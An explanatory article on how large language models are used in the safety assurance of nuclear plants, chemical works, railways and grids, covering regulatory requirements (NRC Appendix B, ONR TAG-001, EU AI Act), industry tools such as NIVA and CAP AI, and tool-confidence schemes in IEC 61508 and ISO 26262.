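# Large language models in the safety assurance of critical infrastructure, and the role of expert validation

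## Safety assurance, and what language models are used for in it

Safety assurance is the work of showing, with argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Organisations that run nuclear plants, chemical works, railways, electricity grids and water systems do this work before starting up an installation and again when they change it significantly. The work mostly produces documents: hazard lists, calculations, drawings, test records, and a written argument that ties them together. Engineers have begun to use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to find, sort, draft and check these documents.

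In safety assurance, an engineer reads a limit, a ranking or a paragraph that a language model produced and uses it to make a decision. The model does not open valves or set signals itself, so it affects safety through these decisions. How much the engineer has to check before deciding depends on what the document is for and how the model arrived at its answer.

### From hazard to argument

A safety case is the documented argument and evidence that a given installation is safe for a given use. American nuclear operators file much the same material under the name "safety analysis report". Operators need an argument because nobody can test the claim directly. A plant whose designers expect a major accident less than once in 100,000 years could run for its whole life without one and still be far more dangerous than they think. So the operator has to reason from things people can check, such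 as how the plant could fail, what would stop the failure, and how well the protection works.

The law makes one organisation, the dutyholder, responsible for keeping an installation safe. The dutyholder is usually the licensee or operator. Its engineers write the safety case, often with contractors. Reviewers who did not help write the case check it, and a senior manager approves it on the dutyholder's behalf. A regulator then examines it. Under many regimes, the installation may not run until the regulator accepts the case or grants a licence, and the dutyholder remains responsible for safety afterwards.

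An invented example shows how the steps depend on each other. A chemical works has a vessel that holds liquid under pressure. In hazard identification, a team asks what could go wrong, and one answer is that somebody closes the outlet while the feed pump keeps running, so that the pressure rises and the vessel bursts. In risk estimation, analysts put numbers on this. Say the outlet closes by mistake once in ten years, and the relief valve, which should open at 10 bar and vent the excess, fails to open one time in 100. The expected frequency of a burst is

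0.1 per year × 0.01 = 0.001 per year,

or once in a thousand years. If the company tolerates such an event no more than once in 100,000 years, the design falls short by a factor of 100. A design measure can close that gap: an automatic trip that stops the pump at high pressure, and that itself fails no more than one time in 100, brings the figure down to 0.00001 per year. The final argument then claims that the vessel is safe against overpressure because it has these two protections. Test records support each failure rate.

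A mistake early in this chain carries through to the end. If the team never thinks of the closed outlet, nobody estimates its frequency and no designer adds the trip. The multiplication also assumes that the relief valve and the trip fail independently. If both sense pressure through the same pipe connection, and solids can block that connection, they may fail together. The true frequency could then be much nearer to once in a thousand years, and the calculation would not show it.

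### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that an output agrees with its sources and follows the prescribed method. Validation means checking that an analysis accurately describes the actual installation and is adequate for the decision it supports.

Suppose inspectors found some years ago that corrosion had thinned the wall of a pressure vessel, and engineers lowered its pressure limit from 10 bar to 8 bar, but nobody updated the drawing. An engineer now asks a language model to fill in a hazard worksheet from the drawings, and the model writes "10 bar". A checker compares the worksheet with the drawing and finds that they agree. The worksheet passes verification with the wrong limit, and repeating the check would not reveal the error because the drawing is also wrong.

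The analysis is still wrong because, although every step of the calculation is correct, it uses the vessel's old pressure limit. The relief valve opens 2 bar above the current limit. To find the error, somebody has to read the inspection report, look at the plate on the vessel, or ask the people who maintain it. A model could help if its document store also held the inspection report, since it might then compare the two figures, but not if nobody had written the change down, which is a real possibility at old installations. Validation therefore calls for a domain expert, a person competent in both the analysis method and the type of installation.

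### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a likely token, appends it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers set the network's billions of internal numbers by training it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers.

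The model doesn't have to look up facts at any point in this loop. When the training text states a fact many times, the correct continuation is usually also a likely one. When the training text rarely or never states it, as with the trip setting of one pump at one plant, the model can still produce a plausible number in the right units, in a confidently worded sentence. A fluent statement with no basis in fact or in the supplied sources is called a hallucination. According to Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026), general models tend to hallucinate when users press them for thermal-hydraulic safety margins, which are roughly how far a reactor's fuel and coolant stay from dangerous temperatures and pressures. This claim comes from people presenting an alternative tool, RADIANT-LLM, and is not a measured error rate.

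The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model answers from passages that a search program fetches from a document store. The search program typically uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to pieces of text so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and gives them to the language model along with the question. The language model then writes an answer and cites the passages. According to Texas A&M Engineering, RADIANT-LLM cites the source's name and page number.

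Retrieval gives the model access to plant documents that were not in its training data, and it gives the reader sources to check. The model still generates its answer by predicting likely tokens, so it can drop a "not" from a passage or cite a passage that does not support its claim. The search can also miss a crucial record, and the model may then answer just as fluently from the records it did get. If the document store contains the old drawing of the vessel, the model can cite it accurately, with the page number, and still give the wrong limit. Retrieval makes verification faster, but it helps very little with validation unless the store includes a record of how the plant has changed.

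### Present uses

Document search is probably the most settled use. Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, has a retrieval tool called Neutron Enterprise that searches millions of pages of records and rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator. The plant's owner, PG&E, aims to use the tool to cut searches from hours to seconds, according to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM.

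Software also sorts defect reports, proposing a category and priority for each. Nuclear plants write up every problem in a "condition report", and Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* describes reports ranging from broken office chairs to leaks and broken piping. Experienced staff spend tens of hours reading them to decide which ones matter and what to do.

In hazard identification, engineers ask a model to fill in worksheet rows, each listing a deviation, its causes, its consequences and the existing safeguards. A team then corrects and extends the rows.

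Models also draft chapters of licence applications. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that the US Energy Department has tried this on a complete application, and quotes an NRC official on his agency's own use of AI. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory who drafts regulatory and safety documents with AI, says in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that the tool gets an expert "between 70 and 90% of the way there". He adds that the expert has to examine the result and remains responsible for it. His figure is an impression from practice. Even if it is right, the expert has to read the whole draft, because the draft does not mark which 10 to 30 per cent is weak.

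Finally, a reviewer can give a model a finished argument and ask for reasons to doubt it, such as a claim without evidence or an unstated assumption. TerraPower, the company building the Natrium reactor in Wyoming, may be doing something similar. Its founder, Bill Gates, said in October 2026 that it uses AI to "check our plans, check our designs", according to Cowboy State Daily, but he did not explain what the checks involve.

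### Adoption in American nuclear plants

An *IEEE Spectrum* report from October 2026, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), found that AI tools had been offered for nearly all of the 94 reactors in the United States that year and accepted for most. The report also stresses that the language models it covers work under human supervision and are kept well away from running the plant.

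Acceptance is only a rough measure of how plants use language models. A plant may count as an adopter whether a few engineers search old records with a tool or the whole site writes its briefings with one. The American Nuclear Society's *AI at work* reports that Southern Nuclear has more than 850 active users of Copilot, Microsoft's general assistant. Maintenance leaders there use it to compile and present performance information, which is useful but very different from hazard analysis.

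The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) is the tool offered to the whole fleet. The Californian company Atomic Canyon developed it with three industry bodies: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which promotes high operating standards and shares event reports among plants; EPRI, a research institute for the power industry; and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a trade association. After a six-month pilot, whose early users included the operator Constellation Energy, Atomic Canyon (2026) announced in August that the three bodies' commercial member plants could use it.

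World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes the two assistants NIVA launched with. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions using NRC guides, INPO standards, EPRI technical reports and similar documents. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events by meaning as well as by keyword, and lets users ask follow-up questions about the results. The second is more directly relevant to hazard identification, because an event at one plant can reveal a way to fail that a team at another plant had not considered.

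Both assistants use retrieval, and both depend on FERMI, a family of models that Atomic Canyon trained with Oak Ridge National Laboratory on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. The company says in World Nuclear News that FERMI handles nuclear terms and acronyms in ways that general-purpose AI cannot. Atomic Canyon describes FERMI as a set of sentence-embedding models, which do the searching. The nuclear training therefore helps to find the right record, but gives no direct assurance about the sentences that a language model then writes from it. The release does not name that language model. The American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* reported in 2025 that the company had also partnered with Idaho National Laboratory to work on benchmarks. Until plants have benchmark results, a buyer must rely mostly on the supplier's claims about the quality of both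 the search and the writing.

*Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a presentation by EPRI's project contact to an NRC symposium in March, labels every screenshot as unverified. It also lists a third module, for troubleshooting, which is meant to help staff draw up plans for degraded components or system conditions. The slides scheduled this module for the second quarter of 2026, but in August Atomic Canyon was still developing it, with a pilot due later in the year. The module will come closer to a safety judgement than the two search assistants do, because planning for a degraded pump requires judging what the pump can still do.

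The other large supplier is Nuclearn, whose products sort defect reports. In the *Spectrum* report, the company claims more than 65 US partners, but not all of them are plants. They include NuScale, a developer of small reactors. SJF Ventures, an investor in Nuclearn, gives more detailed numbers in *Why We Invested in Nuclearn*. It reports that Nuclearn's sorting product, CAP AI, is used at roughly half of the US fleet. It also reports one case in which CAP AI and a companion tool automated 87% of more than 38,000 condition reports and saved over 5,600 hours of engineering time, with "99.95% accuracy in regulatory-critical decision support".

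The time saving is believable, since it works out at about ten minutes for each of some 33,000 automated reports. It is less clear what "automated" means. *Spectrum*'s remark that these models report to humans fits if a person still confirms each category, but fits rather badly if nobody looks at the reports until after the software has filed them.

The distinction matters because the companion tool performs evaluations under the Maintenance Rule, an NRC regulation that requires plants to monitor how well maintenance keeps safety-relevant equipment working. Misfiling a pump failure can delay a repair. It can also leave the failure out of the counts analysts use to estimate how reliable such pumps are, which lowers a number in the risk estimate.

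SJF does not say who determined the correct answers behind its accuracy figure, or which reports the software got wrong. If the figure covers all the automated reports, it implies about 17 errors. If one report in 1,000 were serious, there would be 33 serious reports, and software that misfiled half of them and filed all the rest correctly would also score 99.95%. Before relying on such a tool, a plant needs to know what share of the serious reports it catches, and SJF does not give that figure.

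## What regulators and the law require of the analysis

Most of the law on safety analysis imposes duties that apply to the work and to the organisation relying on it, so it already covers a draft written by a language model. For example, Appendix B, the American rule on quality assurance at nuclear plants, requires a plant to find and correct defects promptly. That duty is the same whether an engineer or a program misfiles the report of a broken pump. The rule does not set a minimum share of serious defect reports that sorting software must catch. Requirements written specifically for AI are few so far, and outside the European Union they are mostly advisory.

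### Appendix B and the model-written draft

*Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, which is Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, dates from 1970. Its 18 criteria apply to all activities, including design, that affect the safety-related functions of a plant's equipment and structures. None of them mentions AI. Whether they apply to a use of a model depends on what people do with the output. An accident analysis falls under Appendix B. A summary of maintenance performance for a weekly meeting normally doesn't, but it would if engineers used it to decide how often to test a safety pump.

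Operators must also describe to the NRC how their quality assurance programme satisfies Appendix B, and must control changes to that programme, according to the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*. An operator that starts using a language model in its design work should therefore check that the description still matches what its engineers do.

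Criterion III, on design control, matters most for a draft. The operator must ensure that its engineers correctly translate the design basis (the functions and limits that the design must meet) into specifications, drawings and procedures. Somebody must check the design, for example through a design review, a second calculation by a different or simpler method, or a test programme. The checkers must not have done the original design, though they may work for the same organisation. The criterion explicitly covers accident, stress, thermal and hydraulic analyses, among other work.

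Suppose an engineer asks a model to draft the overpressure calculation for a vessel, corrects two figures and signs the result. On the most natural reading of Criterion III, she is the designer because no other person did the original work and her corrections are part of it, even though she may feel that she reviewed somebody else's work. A second engineer still has to check the calculation. If the company counts her reading as the independent check, one person will have both designed and checked the calculation, which used to take two people.

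A second model probably could not take that engineer's place. The criterion refers to "individuals or groups", which in a rule from 1970 surely means people. Also, two runs of the same model on the same outdated drawing will probably repeat the same wrong pressure limit, so their agreement is weak evidence. A short hand calculation that starts from the inspection report is a much better check.

Several other criteria affect how a plant can use a model. The NRC wrote them for work done by people, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

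| Criterion | What the operator must do | What this implies for a model-written draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| II, programme | Train people who do work affecting quality until they are proficient | Author and checker know the analysis method and the ways in which the model tends to fail |
| V, instructions | Prescribe the work in written instructions with acceptance criteria | A procedure states which tasks the model may do and what a draft must satisfy before approval |
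| VI, document control | Have authorised people approve documents and changes, and get them to the place of work | The document store holds current revisions, and a regenerated draft goes through review again |
| VII, purchased services | Evaluate the supplier, obtain objective evidence of quality and reassess at intervals | The buyer has evidence about the model it actually uses, and looks again when the supplier changes it |
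| XVI, corrective action | Correct defects and, for significant ones, find the cause and prevent a repeat | After finding an invented figure, staff also look at other drafts from the same set-up |
| XVII, records | Keep retrievable evidence of the work, including reviews and staff qualifications | The file shows what the model produced, what people changed and who checked it |

The records need more care than ordinary office records. A model can answer the same question differently on another day, and suppliers replace their models, so an engineer who discovers an invented failure rate a year later may be unable to reproduce it. If the file includes the model's version, the prompt and the retrieved passages, she can at least find out whether the search retrieved the wrong record or the model misstated the right one. Criterion XVII does not list prompts, so an inspector might accept a less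 detailed file. Criterion XVI is a stronger reason to keep these details, because nobody can prevent a repeat of an error without knowing its cause.

Under Criterion I, an operator may delegate quality assurance work to contractors, agents or consultants but remains responsible for it. If a contractor cannot relieve the operator of that responsibility, a software supplier can hardly do so.

### Gaps in the American guides

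In June 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to assess whether its rules could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute did the study, which the NRC published in October 2024. It covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, in which the NRC describes acceptable ways of meeting its rules. Nuclear Engineering International reports that, for each potential gap, the institute asked whether AI could be used within the guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide gave an evaluator enough to judge the result. The institute identified 71 guides with potential gaps and sorted them into eight categories.

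Many of the gaps concern AI that takes over physical tasks, such as periodic testing, or helps to run the plant. The category of "special computations" is more relevant to safety analysis. Here the institute generally found too little guidance for evaluating a calculation that uses AI. It considered the guides on safety-related software adequate but thought they might need a supplement.

The gap study mentions language models by name in its category on radiation safety. The institute saw a commercial incentive to let them keep track of regulations, recommend actions and perhaps write reports, all of which radiation safety staff traditionally do. The guides imply that only certified professionals may carry out some of these tasks, which reflects requirements in the NRC's regulations. A certified professional can presumably still start from a model's draft, but the gap study does not define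 the point at which she has stopped doing the task herself. She has clearly done it if she takes the measurements, chooses the limits and rewrites the reasoning, but probably not if she reads a finished report for two minutes and signs it.

Most of the regulations specify a task without requiring that a person do it, and they generally leave the method of calculation open. The institute found exceptions for emergency core cooling, which keeps the fuel covered with water after a pipe break, and fracture toughness, a metal's resistance to cracking. For these, the regulations call for physics-based models. A language model could help write the chapter on emergency cooling, but the temperatures in it would have to come from a physics-based code.

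The NRC's website, which now uses "super intelligence" in place of "AI", calls the framework "generally sufficient". *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), a report from the NRC staff group that followed up the study, says that without guidance, both applicants and evaluators find it difficult to judge whether a submission is complete. The rules therefore permit AI, but the people applying them don't yet know what a good submission looks like.

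The working group discussed nine remedies. It preferred guidance, ranging from a desk guide for NRC staff to a single regulatory guide on AI, and put new rulemaking among the four least desirable options, along with making no changes. Dennis also noted that meetings to discuss drafts before an application had proved useful. For an applicant whose safety analysis contains model-written material, this is the most practical advice from the NRC's work on the gaps.

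### The 2026 proposals

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to rewrite much of its reactor licensing system. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page package of 17 measures. None of the 17 provisions summarised in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) concerns AI, but two could affect how operators use it.

A new Appendix T would be a voluntary alternative to Appendix B, with criteria graded by how much each piece of equipment matters to safety. Operators that don't choose it would stay under Appendix B. The NRC would also step back from overseeing suppliers where it considers this appropriate. If those included suppliers of AI tools, the operator's own evaluation of a tool might be the only one.

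The other would let a plant change some of the analysis methods described in its safety analysis report without asking the NRC first, provided it follows an approved programme for verification, validation and the treatment of uncertainty. According to Power Magazine, the NRC would then review how a plant establishes that its models are credible, instead of reviewing each model. This seems to be aimed at simulations of plant behaviour rather than programs that draft prose. It might matter to an operator that wants to replace an approved heat-transfer calculation with a machine-learning approximation.

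The public could comment until 31 August. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh has said he wants the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Appendix B remains the standard until a final rule takes effect.

The NRC has already finalised a narrower rule, which lets applicants reuse test data and analysis from reactor demonstrations run by the Energy and Defense Departments. Companies may well ask models to convert more old material into licence applications as a result. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports the agency's insistence that applicants must still meet every underlying requirement and that it will still review them independently. It also quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell on the loss of the agency's "very senior, most experienced folks". Applicants would be unwise to rely on the NRC's review to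 catch a model's mistakes.

### Britain

British safety law mostly sets goals and leaves the method to the dutyholder. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call the same standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". It roughly means that a company must take a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A nuclear operator therefore does not need a specific rule permitting it to use a language model in its analysis, but it must show that the resulting safety case is sound.

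The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, enforces more specific duties through the conditions attached to each nuclear site licence. ONR's guide *Safety cases* (TAG-001) lists three relevant conditions. Licence Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Condition 14 requires adequate arrangements for producing safety cases, and an operator's rules for using a model naturally belong in those arrangements. Condition 15 requires periodic review, normally at least every ten years. A reviewer in 2036 may therefore have to judge an argument drafted in 2026 by a model long since retired, which is another reason to keep good records.

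TAG-001, which ONR published in June 2026 to replace two older guides, states that a safety case should disclose where and how its authors used AI, including safety-significant use in drafting text, compiling arguments or carrying out analysis. The dutyholder should apply "appropriate oversight" to satisfy itself that the material suits its purpose and that safety is assured.

TAG-001 advises inspectors and, unlike a licence condition, does not bind operators, but an operator now knows that an inspector may ask which parts of a safety case a model wrote. ONR does not explain how much oversight is appropriate, though its general expectations of a safety case's owner give some indication. The owner must understand the case, its assumptions and the limits derived from it, and must have the technical ability to act on work that others produced. It should also involve the people who use the case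 in preparing it, so that the case reflects how the plant really operates. An operator does not meet these expectations if its engineers cannot explain why a model-written chapter gives 8 bar as the limit, even if 8 bar is correct.

Using language models to write longer safety cases would conflict with the wider purpose of the new guide. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, ONR says it wants dutyholders to return to practical documents that they use to run their sites safely, after years of cases written largely to satisfy the regulatory process. TAG-001 has an appendix on the shortcomings of the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in 2006. Models can produce long, plausible text quickly and easily, but an operator that uses one to triple the length of its safety case will have made the case harder to use and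 check.

ONR has also studied AI through "sandboxing", in which regulators and companies work through a realistic application together before anyone seeks permission for it. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) found no fundamental reason why its two applications would be incompatible with British rules. Both used supervised machine learning to interpret and classify images. Developers can test such a system against images that people have already labelled, but a safety argument has no comparable set of correct answers, so the finding provides little evidence about generated safety cases. ONR states that the report is not a formal regulatory position.

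*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by ONR and its Canadian and American counterparts, CNSC and NRC, is more relevant, although it isn't binding either. It sorts uses of AI by how autonomously the system acts and how much harm its failure could do. A tool that helps to design or maintain a safety system has little autonomy but could do a lot of harm. People have time to check its output before acting on it. The regulators conclude that any output needs a robust verification process because an unrevealed error could significantly affect safety.

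That conclusion relies almost entirely on the human check, and the same paper explains why the check may be weak. People who see a system work well most of the time can come to assume it is always right, and then they no longer serve as a backup. The regulators also wrote that no method existed to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, so an analyst cannot give the model a failure rate and multiply it by the checker's, as one would with the relief valve and the trip.

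ONR says it is working with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and other national regulators on guidance for the safe use of AI. Even the three regulators that wrote the joint paper are not bound by one another's decisions to accept a use of AI.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a binding law specifically on AI. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One high-risk category, in Annex III, covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. To decide whether a drafting tool falls in this category, a company has to work through the definition in order.

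The first test is whether the Act lists the sector. The list includes waterworks and electricity grids, and plausibly nuclear power stations, because they supply electricity. It does not include chemical works or railways. For railways, the Act relies largely on separate legislation on rail equipment.

Next, the tool has to be a "safety component". Article 3 of the 2024 text defines this as a component of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A program that drafts a hazard analysis for engineers to review is probably outside this category, because it is not a component of the pressure vessel or its protection system, and several people have to act on the worksheet before anything happens. A very broad reading of the second half of the definition could include it, since the vessel may eventually burst if the model writes 10 bar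 in place of 8 and nobody notices. But Recital 55 of the Act supports the narrower reading. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, and gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example. The answer would change if the operator fed the program's limits straight into a pressure controller.

If a tool does count as a safety component, Article 6 still offers an exemption for systems that do not pose a significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify if it only performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as searching, indexing or translating documents, which are examples given in Recital 53. An assistant that finds old inspection reports fits this condition quite well, but a model that proposes the list of hazards fits much less well, because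 a hazard missing from the list may never be considered in the decision. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning.

The Act also requires the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Companies with a borderline tool should compare it with those examples before relying on the recitals.

The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU set these later dates in an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A tool outside the high-risk category is still subject to the ordinary safety law that applies to the plant using it.

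### Railways and the independent assessor

Rail law goes further than Appendix B in specifying who must do the analysis. Under EU Implementing Regulation 402/2013, a company that proposes a significant change to a railway, such as a new signalling system, must identify all reasonably foreseeable hazards using "wide-ranging expertise from a competent team". It must keep the results in a hazard record and show that it has controlled each risk, either by applying a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already known to be safe, or estimating the risk explicitly. Great Britain kept its own version of these rules after leaving the EU.

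A model can suggest hazards to a team with wide-ranging expertise, but a company that sent the model's list to two specialists for comment would struggle to show that it had used such a team, however good the list was. People with local knowledge, such as a signaller who knows that drivers misread a particular signal in low sun, have to contribute to the analysis.

An independent assessment body then examines how the company applied the process and the results. The company considers the assessor's report and declares that it has controlled the identified hazards to an acceptable level. The rules on independence apply to people and organisations but do not cover tools. If the company and the assessor both ask the same model what could go wrong, they may overlook the same hazard while satisfying every formal requirement. An assessor can reduce this risk by listing hazards itself before reading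 the company's list, and by asking which model the company used.

### Plant data and confidentiality

A model can compare a drawing with an inspection report only if it has both, and the law limits where some documents can be processed. In the United States, details of a nuclear plant's physical protection, such as guard procedures and alarm layouts, can be Safeguards Information. Under section 73.22 of the NRC's regulations, staff may process this information only on a stand-alone computer with no connection to a network that unauthorised people can use. That rules out public chatbots and company-wide assistants on the ordinary office network, even if the supplier promises never to train on the data.

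American export rules for nuclear technology, in Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations, control the transfer of reactor technology to other countries and to foreign nationals. Where a supplier keeps its servers, and who can log in to maintain them, may therefore matter even for an engineering document with no security marking.

In Britain, the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 require companies that hold sensitive nuclear information to protect it against loss, theft and unauthorised disclosure. Section 79 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes it a crime to disclose information that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site, if the person intends that harm or is reckless about it. An engineer who pastes a restricted drawing into an unapproved website could therefore create a legal risk for themselves as well as for their company.

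Retrieval systems need particular care because they copy documents into a searchable store. A user who could previously open only one folder may be able to search all of them. Documents that are harmless on their own can also reveal a weakness in combination, for instance a cable route in one report and the date of a maintenance outage in another. The store should enforce the same access rights as the original records, and security staff should review the collection as a whole before the system is used.

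Keeping sensitive records out of the store is often the right decision, but it weakens the analysis. The missing documents may describe the barriers, doors and backup supplies that a safety argument depends on. As when the search misses a record, the draft will usually show no sign of the gap, so whoever checks it needs a list of what the operator withheld and clearance to read it.

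## Deciding how much confidence the model needs as a tool

A plant that follows Appendix B has a second person check a model-written accident analysis, but the rule doesn't give a method for working out how reliable the model must be. Standards for safety-related software do, because programmers depend on other programs that can go wrong. A compiler, for instance, translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. If it mistranslates one line, the trip that should stop a pump at high pressure may fail, even though the programmer wrote the line correctly.

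Engineers who assess such a tool ask whether a fault in it could introduce an error into the safety system or leave an existing one undiscovered and, if so, how likely a later step is to catch that error. A tool whose mistakes will almost certainly be caught needs little evidence of its own quality. Otherwise, the company needs tool qualification, the evidence a standard requires before anyone may rely on a tool's output without fully checking it.

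### The classes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as that trip. It covers "off-line support tools", which engineers use during development but do not run in the plant. El-Sayed (2024) explains the current edition's three classes of tool in *IEC 61508*, a set of slides from the testing company UL Solutions.

| Class | Possible effect on the safety system's executable code | Example |
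| --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | None, because the output does not contribute to the code | Text editor |
| T2 | Can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one | Program that measures test coverage |
| T3 | Can create a defect, because the output contributes directly or indirectly to the code | Optimising compiler |

For a T3 tool, the company needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. It also has to qualify each new version.

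A model that drafts a hazard analysis generates no code, so on a literal reading it belongs in T1 with the text editor. El-Sayed considers it a deficiency in the standard that safety-analysis tools end up in T1, because nobody then has to assess the risk from their errors, even if those errors affect safety. His criticism applies to safety-analysis tools in general and fits language models well. A text editor keeps what the engineer typed, but a model can leave the closed outlet off the list of hazards. The program is then written without a trip, and even a perfect compiler won't correct the omission.

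The nearly complete third edition would change the method. The contents list of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of its software part, includes a mandatory annex on confidence in support tools, with a clause on classifying each tool in the context of its use. According to El-Sayed's slides on an earlier draft, the confidence required depends on whether the tool can introduce errors or only miss them, how important the affected function is, and where someone would catch the error. A check on the tool's own input or output is best, a check on data derived from the output is weaker, and having neither is worst.

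A tool that generates material for the most critical functions needs a confidence level, on a scale from 1 to 4, of 1 in the best case, 3 with the weaker check and 4 with neither check. For the least critical functions, the level never exceeds 1. These details may have changed since 2024. IEC has scheduled voting to close on 13 November 2026, so the 2010 edition still applies.

### Impact, detection and confidence in ISO 26262

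ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, already takes the later check into account. Part 8 grades a tool on two scales, as described in Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials*. Tool impact is TI1 if the company can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce a safety-relevant error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 in all other cases. Tool error detection is TD1 if there is high confidence that the malfunction and its wrong output will be prevented or detected, TD2 if confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise. The two grades together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

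| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at tool confidence level 1 (TCL1) needs no qualification. The name is confusing because the highest level, TCL3, is for the tools that need the most evidence and should worry a company most.

Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* shows how a supplier applied the scheme to Reactis, a program for testing control software. The company's engineers used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which a team applies guide words such as "more" or "no" to each part of a process to find dangerous deviations. They listed the ways Reactis could malfunction and graded each one. The impact was TI2 in every use, and most uses had at least one malfunction at TD3, so Reactis was generally classified as TCL3. The level therefore depends on the malfunction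 that users are least likely to notice, even if they are good at catching the others.

The same program can have different confidence levels in different projects. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* notes that impact, detection and the resulting level all depend on how the tool is used. The consultancy LHP therefore advises companies to work out the level for each AI workflow rather than assume TCL1.

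Aviation has a separate standard for this, DO-330, with five qualification levels. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that DO-330 applies when an organisation intends to rely on a tool's output without fully verifying it by hand.

### Extending the schemes to hazard analysis

All these schemes were written for tools used to develop software and electronics. They apply only by analogy to a model that drafts a hazard analysis for a chemical works, and no inspector has to accept "TCL1" as an argument. Their reasoning about errors and later checks carries over well, but their qualification methods do not.

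ISO 26262 comes closest because its tool clause covers modelling and analysis tools as well as compilers, according to itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*. At least one company, the chipmaker NVIDIA, has also used it for generative AI. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) presents the company's AI reviewer of software requirements as a tool classified under the standard. However, reviewing requirements for vehicle software is quite different from analysing the hazards of a pressure vessel.

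Recent standards on AI and functional safety so far cover the use of AI in engineering only in outline. The international technical report TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), includes usage levels for AI that engineers use only during development. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, and additional methods can make up for what those standards lack for Class II. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall in Class II or III. A commercial language model whose supplier publishes little about its development probably belongs in Class III.

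TR 5469 also has a narrower scope than a hazard analysis. It deals with protective functions, so it would cover a model that helps develop the high-pressure trip. It offers no method for AI used in inherently safer design, such as making the vessel strong enough to withstand the pump's full pressure.

A fuller series, TS 22440, is in preparation. According to BSI, its scope includes the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) reports that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which could become the first direct guidance on how much confidence a model needs as a tool. The comment period on the part containing worked examples closed only in April 2026.

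Researchers have meanwhile proposed schemes for language models themselves. In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) rate risk by the impact of a wrong output and the model's autonomy, because autonomy determines how far a person can still correct the output. They class a checker that suggests better wording for requirements as low risk because an engineer must approve each change, and they expect the engineer to detect deviations immediately. They class a program that tells people with little legal training whether a law applies as high risk because the users cannot judge the answer.

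Their two examples suggest that approval should count as a check only if the person approving could have recognised the mistake, which is a stricter rule than the framework contains. Under that rule, an engineer who has never worked with relief valves is in much the same position as the user without legal training, even though he clicks "approve" on every line.

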